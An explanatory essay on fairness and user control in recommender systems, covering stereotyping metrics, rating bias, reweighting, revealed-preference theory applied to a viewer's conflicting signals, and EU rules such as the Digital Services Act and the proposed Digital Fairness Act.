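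Unusual tastes are a problem within every group. Ahn and Lin (2023), in *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, studied film recommenders that treat people as typical members of their group. They measured how far the mix of genres in a person's recommendations departed from the mix that person had watched:

miscalibration = sum over genres of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is a genre's share of what the person watched and q is its share of the recommendations. Miscalibration is 0 when p and q match for every genre. If an app recommends 30% documentaries and 70% thrillers to everyone, miscalibration is about 0.02 for a viewer who watches 40% documentaries and 60% thrillers, and about 0.34 for one who watches 70% documentaries and 30% thrillers. Ahn and Lin found that stereotyping and related errors were worst for women, older people and anyone with atypical tastes. Simpler algorithms stereotyped people more, while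 complex ones distorted the overall mix of genres more.

Comparing groups by one trait at a time can miss large differences. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* warns that recommendations can look fair by gender and by age but be extremely unfair when the two are combined. The following example shows the share of recommendations that people click on in four groups of equal size.

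| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 40 and over | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A company that checked only the averages would find no gap, although younger women and older men get half as many useful recommendations as everyone else.

### What accuracy on clicks leaves out

In most of these comparisons, researchers hide some of each person's past choices and check whether the recommender ranks them highly. If it instead suggests a documentary the viewer would have loved but had never seen, the test usually counts this as a mistake. The test therefore favours popular items, which people were more likely to have come across, and undervalues recommenders that help people with niche tastes.

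A group can also get poor recommendations even when the system's predictions are accurate. Suppose the app from the start of this section has only shown thrillers. Viewers who prefer documentaries still pick a thriller on some evenings, and the system learns to predict which one.

| Per 100 recommendations | Viewers who prefer thrillers | Viewers who prefer documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, all correctly predicted | 30 | 30 |
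| Clicks they were glad of afterwards | 24 | 12 |

The app serves one group worse than the other, but it appears to serve them equally well when judged by clicks. To detect the difference, its operators would need to ask people about what they watched. They would also need to calculate the value-faithfulness of clicks separately for each group, because a single figure for all users would be too high for documentary fans. Ahn and Lin's measure has the same weakness as clicks, because it treats what people have watched as their actual preference.

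Low accuracy doesn't always mean poor service. An older viewer may be harder to predict because they have broader tastes, or because they use the app only to find programmes that friends have mentioned. Differences in accuracy are a reason to survey each group to find out whether some are less satisfied.

### Are people's answers fairer?

Explicit signals also favour popular items. Mansoury and colleagues found that high ratings cluster on items that already have many ratings, so a recommender trained on stars can favour those items both for having more ratings and for having higher ones. To counter this, they replaced each rating with its percentile among all the ratings for the same item. Suppose a popular film has eight ratings of 5 and two of 4, while an obscure one has one rating of 5, three of 4 and six of 3. If tied ratings count as half below and half above, the obscure film's 4 is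 at the 75th percentile and counts for more than the popular film's 5, which is at the 60th.

Across six algorithms and four datasets, this method made exposure fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. However, it discards information about quality. If everyone gives a film 5 because it is excellent, none of those ratings will stand out. The method also can't be applied to clicks, which have no scale.

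Careful ratings can also reflect prejudice. Rice Business describes research by Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles, published in *Nature* in 2025, on a platform where customers rated workers. Under a five-star system, non-White workers got lower ratings and earned less. After the platform switched to a thumbs up or down, both gaps disappeared. About 85% of customers had been giving five stars, so the change lost little information. In *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers suggest that the simpler question made customers focus on whether the worker had done the job well, which left less room for subtle bias.

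The platform did not announce the switch, so customers could not prepare for it, but other changes at the same time could have contributed. Online experiments support the researchers' account. Under the five-star scale, people who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-White workers low ratings. These results complicate Agan and colleagues' argument, because rating a worker is more deliberate than scrolling past a post. A question's wording and scale may matter as much as the thought people give it.

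Groups may also use the same scale differently. In the American Facebook audit, Black participants tended to give higher scores than others. If a platform counted every 4 or 5 as a "yes", it could conclude that one group was happier with its recommendations when that group only scored more generously. Agan and colleagues compared each score with the same person's average to correct for this, and got similar results from the raw scores. This adjustment is sensible for ranking one person's posts, but it would be a mistake when checking whether groups are equally satisfied, because it would remove any real difference between them.

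### What reweighting can repair

Surveys and controls are fair only if the people who use them resemble those who don't, whereas clicks come from everyone who uses the service. Very few people tap "not interested", and some groups may tap it more than others because they know where the button is, trust it to work or have the interface in their own language. If 4% of 1,000 younger users and 1% of 1,000 older users tap it in a given month, the feedback comes from 40 younger users and 10 older ones.

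| | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|
| People who tap | 40 | 10 |
| Share of the unweighted data | 80% | 20% |
| Weight on each person | 25 | 100 |
| Share after weighting | 50% | 50% |

The weights give each group equal influence, but ten people represent 1,000. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 2,000² ÷ 125,000, or 32, so the 50 people provide about as much information as 32 equally weighted people. A platform could avoid some of this loss by asking more older users directly.

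As with surveys, weighting doesn't help if the ten older people have different tastes from the other 990, perhaps because the ten are unusually confident with technology. A platform also can't weight the answers of people who left before it asked them.

Agan and colleagues suggest using a small survey to correct the ranking, much as Kleinberg and colleagues proposed for the inversion problem. If people say they want a certain kind of post more than their clicks suggest, the ranking moves those posts up. The platform doesn't have to decide in advance which groups suffer from bias, or record anyone's race. But any bias in the survey answers carries over into the ranking, and on politics the correction might move opponents' posts down.

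A platform that has no survey answers can use Kleinberg and colleagues' idea of comparing hasty actions with more deliberate ones to calculate a correction. Suppose haste lowers likes on out-group posts by six percentage points and comments by two. The platform sees only the four-point gap. If it knows that haste affects likes three times as much as comments, it can work out that comments are two points too low and correct them. In practice, it would have to estimate that ratio from surveys about how much thought people give each action, and people may like and comment on different posts for reasons unrelated to haste.

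Another approach is to change the mix of people in the training data. Ahn and Lin gave more weight to under-represented groups and individuals by repeating their records. This reduced stereotyping and improved the quality of recommendations. However, *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) found that, for a recommender based on a language model, balancing the training data by gender made recommendations less accurate overall and did not narrow any of the measured gaps between women and men.

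The two studies used different systems and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. One possible explanation for their different results is that Ahn and Lin's method also targeted individuals whom the system stereotyped. Balancing by gender gives more weight to women with unusual tastes, but also to women with mainstream tastes, whom the system may already have been serving well.

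## When words and behaviour conflict, which should a recommender follow?

Even with fair and accurate data about everyone, a platform has to decide what to do when one person's signals conflict. Suppose a viewer finds her feed upsetting and asks for fewer disaster videos in the settings. Four days later an earthquake hits a city abroad, and that night she watches six videos of collapsed buildings. The platform now has one explicit signal against disaster videos and six implicit signals in favour of them.

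These signals may not conflict, because she asked for fewer disaster videos, not none. Suppose the app used to show her 20 a week, of which she watched 12. After her request, it shows only the eight she is most likely to watch, and she watches six. Her tastes are the same, but her watch rate has risen from 60% to 75% because the app removed the videos she was less likely to watch. A recommender that took this as growing interest would start showing her more disaster videos again, against her request.

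The signals also concern different options. By Samuelson's condition, a choice reveals a preference only among the options that were available. On Thursday night she could watch the video on her screen or swipe to the next one, but no swipe would have given her a feed with fewer such videos. She can, without contradiction, want fewer of them in her feed and still want to watch one when it appears.

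### Why she watched

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that choices alone don't identify preferences. People who follow a moral code, for example, may act as if they cared about one another's interests when they don't. Sen thought economists had overestimated how hard it is to learn what people want by asking them, and underestimated how hard it is to infer it from their behaviour.

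In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who helps others because their suffering makes her miserable acts from sympathy, and helping makes her feel better too. Someone who helps because she thinks it is right, even if it leaves her worse off, acts from commitment. Our viewer may have watched the earthquake videos because she felt she shouldn't look away from the victims. Or she may have asked for fewer of them, despite finding them gripping, because she thinks it is wrong to treat deaths as entertainment. Both what she watches and what she asks for can express a commitment, so neither automatically measures what is good for her.

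Sen also suggested that people can rank their own possible preferences. For example, someone may prefer disaster videos to cooking videos and wish she didn't. She can express that wish in a written request but not through what she watches. On Sen's account, the recommender should therefore give her words independent weight and ask about her reasons, though the account doesn't imply that her words should always override her behaviour.

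Daniel Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) puts more emphasis on beliefs. Hausman defines a preference as a comparison that takes in everything that matters to the person, including the moral commitments that Sen kept separate. A person's choices then depend on both her preferences and her beliefs. Suppose a viewer opens a video of collapsing buildings because its caption says it shows her cousin's street, but the footage is ten years old and from another country. The system records her click as interest in collapsing buildings, although she opened the video for news of her cousin.

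Christoph Trattner, who studies news recommenders, makes a similar point about watch time in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026). People may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. On Hausman's view, a recommender should find out which reason applies before it updates the user's profile. Asking the user a short question after the sixth video would be more informative than recording a seventh view.

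Johanna Thoma defends a modest version of revealed preference in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). Thoma accepts that an observer must know something about a person's beliefs to describe the options that person thinks she has. But once the options are described correctly, the person's preferences can be just the pattern of her choices among them. Described this way, the viewer chose "possible news of my cousin" over "the next video", and on Sunday she chose "a feed with fewer disaster videos" over "the feed I have now".

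Using a setting is also a choice, so this theory doesn't favour the views over the request. A recommender that followed it would use Sunday's choice to decide how many disaster videos to include and Thursday's to decide which ones. However, Thoma defends a way of describing and predicting choices, so a platform that promises to make its users better off needs a further argument.

### Discarding suspect choices

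Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer one in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They keep choice as the guide to welfare, but allow an economist to ignore choices that people made under suspect conditions. In their framework, a choice situation consists of a set of options and the conditions in which the person chooses, such as the time of day or the wording of a question. Then

x is unambiguously better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, in any of the choice situations that count.

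A real conflict would require the viewer to face the same options twice. Suppose the app asks her again on Thursday night whether she wants more disaster videos, and she taps "yes".

| When she chooses | Options | Conditions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday morning | Few or many disaster videos | On the settings page, with nothing playing | Few |
| Thursday night | Few or many disaster videos | In a prompt after the sixth video | Many |

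If both choices count, the theory ranks neither feed as unambiguously better for her. To rank them, the platform must find a reason to discard one of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. These visitors step out because they failed to notice the traffic, not because they want to be hit, and there is evidence of that failure besides the choice itself.

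The platform could discard Thursday's choice if tests showed that people often mistook the prompt for a "next video" button. It could discard Sunday's if the setting's label had misled her. The late hour alone is not enough reason to discard a choice, because the evidence for decision fatigue is weak.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this kind of approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that much of behavioural welfare economics treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. The economist "purifies" the person's choices by removing the mistakes, and treats what remains as her true preferences. But they argue that psychology gives no reason to think this inner agent exists. They imagine a diner with unlimited powers of reasoning who still wants cake more when it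 is at the front of the counter. The diner has made no error of logic, so better reasoning would not reveal which desire is the true one.

The same may be true of our viewer. Perhaps she wants fewer disaster videos on a quiet Sunday and more after an earthquake. If so, her two choices would still differ even if every distraction were removed.

This objection is much stronger against correcting for moods than against correcting for factual errors. If the viewer would have swiped past the old footage had she known what it was, she made a mistake by her own standards, and we can see this without assuming that she has a complete hidden ranking of videos. A platform can therefore disregard views that came from false captions, confusing buttons or autoplay in an empty room, but it has much less reason to decide which of her moods reflects what she really wants.

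In his later book, *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Robert Sugden suggests judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without first working out what those people truly prefer. By that standard, the recommender should offer a setting that works, keep disaster coverage easy to find through search, and let her reverse the setting whenever she likes.

None of these positions justifies treating her six views as a withdrawal of her request. They differ mainly on what the platform should do if she later says something different.

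### Who is being paternalistic?

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for her own good without her consent. A platform that holds back disaster videos at a viewer's request isn't being paternalistic, even if she keeps watching them, just as a friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes at her request isn't overruling her. The platform would be paternalistic if it refused to bring the videos back when she asked, or if it also held them back from people who never asked it to.

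Ranking by behaviour is not neutral either. If the platform restores the videos because she watched six, it assumes it knows what she wants better than she does. This is paternalism in the ordinary sense if the platform does it for her benefit. If it does it instead because disaster videos keep people on the app, it isn't being paternalistic, but it shows no more respect for her judgement.

Switching off personalisation wouldn't be neutral. In a chronological feed, a user who asked for fewer disaster videos might see more of them on the night of an earthquake. Whatever the platform does will favour some of her choices over others, so it should favour those she understood and can easily reverse.

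### Changed minds

The viewer may really have changed her mind, and six views are some evidence that she has. Suppose one in ten people who make such a request change their minds within a week. On the night of a major earthquake, 60% of those people watch six disaster videos, and so do 30% of the people who still want fewer. Among everyone who watches six, the share who have changed their minds is

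(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.06 ÷ 0.33 = 18%

So the views nearly double the chance that she has changed her mind, but she probably hasn't. What the platform should do also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let c be the chance that she has changed her mind, A the harm of keeping a request she no longer wants, and B the harm of dropping one she still wants. Keeping the request does less expected harm if

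c × A < (1 − c) × B

If dropping a request the user still wants is four times as harmful as keeping one she no longer wants, the platform should keep the request unless the probability that she has changed her mind is above 80%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Wrongly dropping a request is more harmful when settings are hard to find, because the user has to search for them again. But wrongly keeping one can also be more harmful than it looks, because people seldom notice what a feed leaves out.

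A few days later, when no disaster video is on the screen, the platform can reduce its uncertainty by asking her once whether she wants to keep the setting. If she says no, that would be good evidence that she has changed her mind, unless the app had ignored her request in the meantime and the feed had changed her tastes.

Some requests are temporary. Someone whose brother is at sea may want no shipwrecks in her feed until he gets home. If she can set an end date, the platform doesn't have to guess when her request expires, and a forgotten request can't affect her feed for years. Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period, but the company decides how long that period lasts.

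### People who appear in neither signal

The viewer's words and behaviour both concern what she wants to see. Neither reflects the interests of other people the videos affect, such as an injured man whom a stranger filmed in the rubble, or people who flee their homes because a fake video shows a dam bursting. Even if she asked for more of these videos and enjoyed every one, so that her words and behaviour agreed, the videos would still harm those people.

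A platform therefore needs separate grounds for limiting harmful videos. It can remove the fake dam video because it endangers other people, without claiming to know what the viewer would want on reflection. This reason is more honest than calling the video "low quality" for her, and it doesn't depend on which theory of preference is correct. But a company could describe almost anything it dislikes as harmful to others, so it should have to name the harm and give evidence of it.

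### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some choice between recommenders. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Recommender system transparency*, requires online platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommendations, why they matter, and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users choose and change their preferred one at any time, using a control in the part of the app where the content is ranked.

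According to Prighter's *Recommender systems*, Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one option for each recommender that is not based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests. The viewer is therefore entitled to a Facebook feed that isn't based on profiling. Neither article explicitly requires a "fewer disaster videos" button or sets out how long its effect must last.

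Facebook and Instagram let users select a feed without profiling, but switched them back to a profiled one when they reopened the app or moved between sections. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta, and on 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered the company to preserve each user's choice. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, reports that the court considered the switching a "dark pattern", a design that undermines users' choices, because having to choose repeatedly wears people out.

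The court also did not accept that moving between sections after choosing a feed was "a deliberate choice to undo that selection" (quoted in Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). By the same reasoning, our viewer did not deliberately undo her request by watching six videos. But the comparison isn't exact, because watching disaster videos is at least some evidence of interest in them, while opening Instagram's Reels section reveals almost nothing about whether someone wants profiling. The case also concerned a choice between whole feeds, which the Act covers explicitly.

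In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (March 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. Meta had dropped its challenge to the finding that it broke the law for that appeal only, and it intends to contest the finding in full proceedings. It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order protects only users in the Netherlands, where most people got the lasting setting in January 2026.

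Fabbri notes that the European Commission had not officially interpreted this part of Article 27 by July 2026. Ireland's media regulator opened inquiries into Facebook's and Instagram's recommender feeds in May, and Meta has asked a court to halt them, according to *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (The Irish Times, 2026).

### Stronger rules for children

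The Commission has been more specific about users under 18. Its guidelines of July 2025 recommend that feedback on recommendations have swift, direct and lasting effects, and that young people be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently. If our viewer were 16, a platform that followed the guidelines would keep following her request even after she spent a night watching earthquake videos. The guidelines are not binding, as Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms protect minors as the Digital Services Act requires.

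In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would make some of the guidelines' measures binding. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the Act's design rules, which cover recommenders, would apply to every user unless the service had established that they were over 18. Other parts of the proposal would override both children's words and their behaviour. Dreyer reports that 13- and 14-year-olds could use social media for at most an hour a day, and parents could lower but not raise this limit. This is openly paternalistic, which is easier to defend for a 13-year-old than for an adult.

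### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November, the Commission announced the Digital Fairness Act, a proposal that would also protect adults, in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

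Article 17 of the proposal would mostly require companies to let people switch off features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that this leaves the work to users. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted them off unless people opt in.

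That figure comes from people who already favoured regulation, so it doesn't measure what users in general want. But the default matters a lot, because many people keep it. Leaving autoplay on treats continued watching as consent, while turning it off assumes that people would rather stop. People can still decide for themselves under either default, as long as the setting is easy to change.

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that the proposal confuses addiction with attention. It notes that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and asks whether books and television would also count as addictive if the criterion is "excessive" use. The proposal's wording is loose, but people can use an app more than they want to without having a disorder. Testing what people would choose in advance, as Allcott and colleagues do, would answer much of the objection, because most readers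 don't ask for help to stop reading.

The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. This puts watching a seventh video in the same legal category as buying something, so rules against distorting consumers' decisions could apply to it. Another provision would ban repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision. An app that asked our viewer every night whether she wanted her disaster videos back might break that rule, although a single reminder probably would not. Being able to turn off autoplay might have helped her on Thursday, but it would not settle how long her request about disaster videos should last.

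### Trattner's proposal

Trattner proposes that when a user explicitly pauses or removes a topic, the change should hold for its stated duration unless the user deliberately alters it. Under this proposal, the platform may keep adapting its response to a softer request to "show less" based on the user's behaviour, provided it makes this clear.

| Request | When it ends | Can watching weaken it? |
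|---|---|---|
| "Show me less of this" | The platform may adjust it over time | Yes, if the platform has explained this |
| "Pause this for a month" | After a month, or when she changes it | No |
| "Remove this until further notice" | When she changes it | No |

Our viewer asked for fewer disaster videos, so Trattner's rule would let the platform respond to what she watched on Thursday, provided it told her beforehand that this could happen and offered her a pause or a removal as firmer options. This seems sensible, because "less" is vague and the platform has to learn how much less she means. But a request that six views could cancel entirely would hardly be worth making, so even a "show less" setting should have a minimum effect.

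Trattner would also have platforms let people suspend one interest without losing the rest of their profile, and explain what they will recommend instead. If a user asks to stop being recommended disaster videos, the platform should not unfollow her local newspaper or hide its reports from search. This makes her less likely to miss news of a flood in her own town, which is one of the more serious risks of a lasting removal. The platform could also exempt official emergency warnings, if it told her so when she made the request.

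Mistakes in classifying videos are harder to avoid. Suppose the app considers 1,000 videos for her each week, 50 of them about disasters. Its classifier recognises 90% of those, but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 950.

| Per week | Removed | Still eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster videos | 45 | 5 |
| Other videos | 19 | 931 |

About 30% of the videos the app removes are ones the user never objected to, such as a lecture on how earthquakes form. If the removal is permanent, these mistakes recur every week, and she can't correct them by clicking on videos she doesn't see. Trattner recognises that classification will be imperfect and wants the app to explain how it interpreted a request, so that the user can correct the interpretation. A list of recently removed videos would help, though checking it would take effort.

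Lasting requests can also remain in force after the reason for them has passed. Someone who removed a topic during a family crisis may forget that she did, and the platform can't tell from her behaviour whether she now wants it back. An annual reminder would catch many of these cases. Lasting requests also reduce viewing, at least in the short term, which gives the platform a reason to make the softer option more prominent than the firm one.

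Trattner suggests that auditors test whether removed topics come back early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because the supply of videos changes. Suppose disaster videos made up 20% of a viewer's feed before she asked to see fewer of them and 5% afterwards. In the week of an earthquake, they rise to 40% for similar users and 10% for her. Their share of her feed has doubled, so she may think the setting has failed, but it is a quarter of what it would have been without the setting.

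These tests would show whether controls work as described, but Trattner doesn't claim that they would improve anyone's mental health. Better controls also can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. Even the regulator is unsure how many people would use better controls. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the Commission advertised for outside experts to help it understand, among other things, how often people change their recommender settings.
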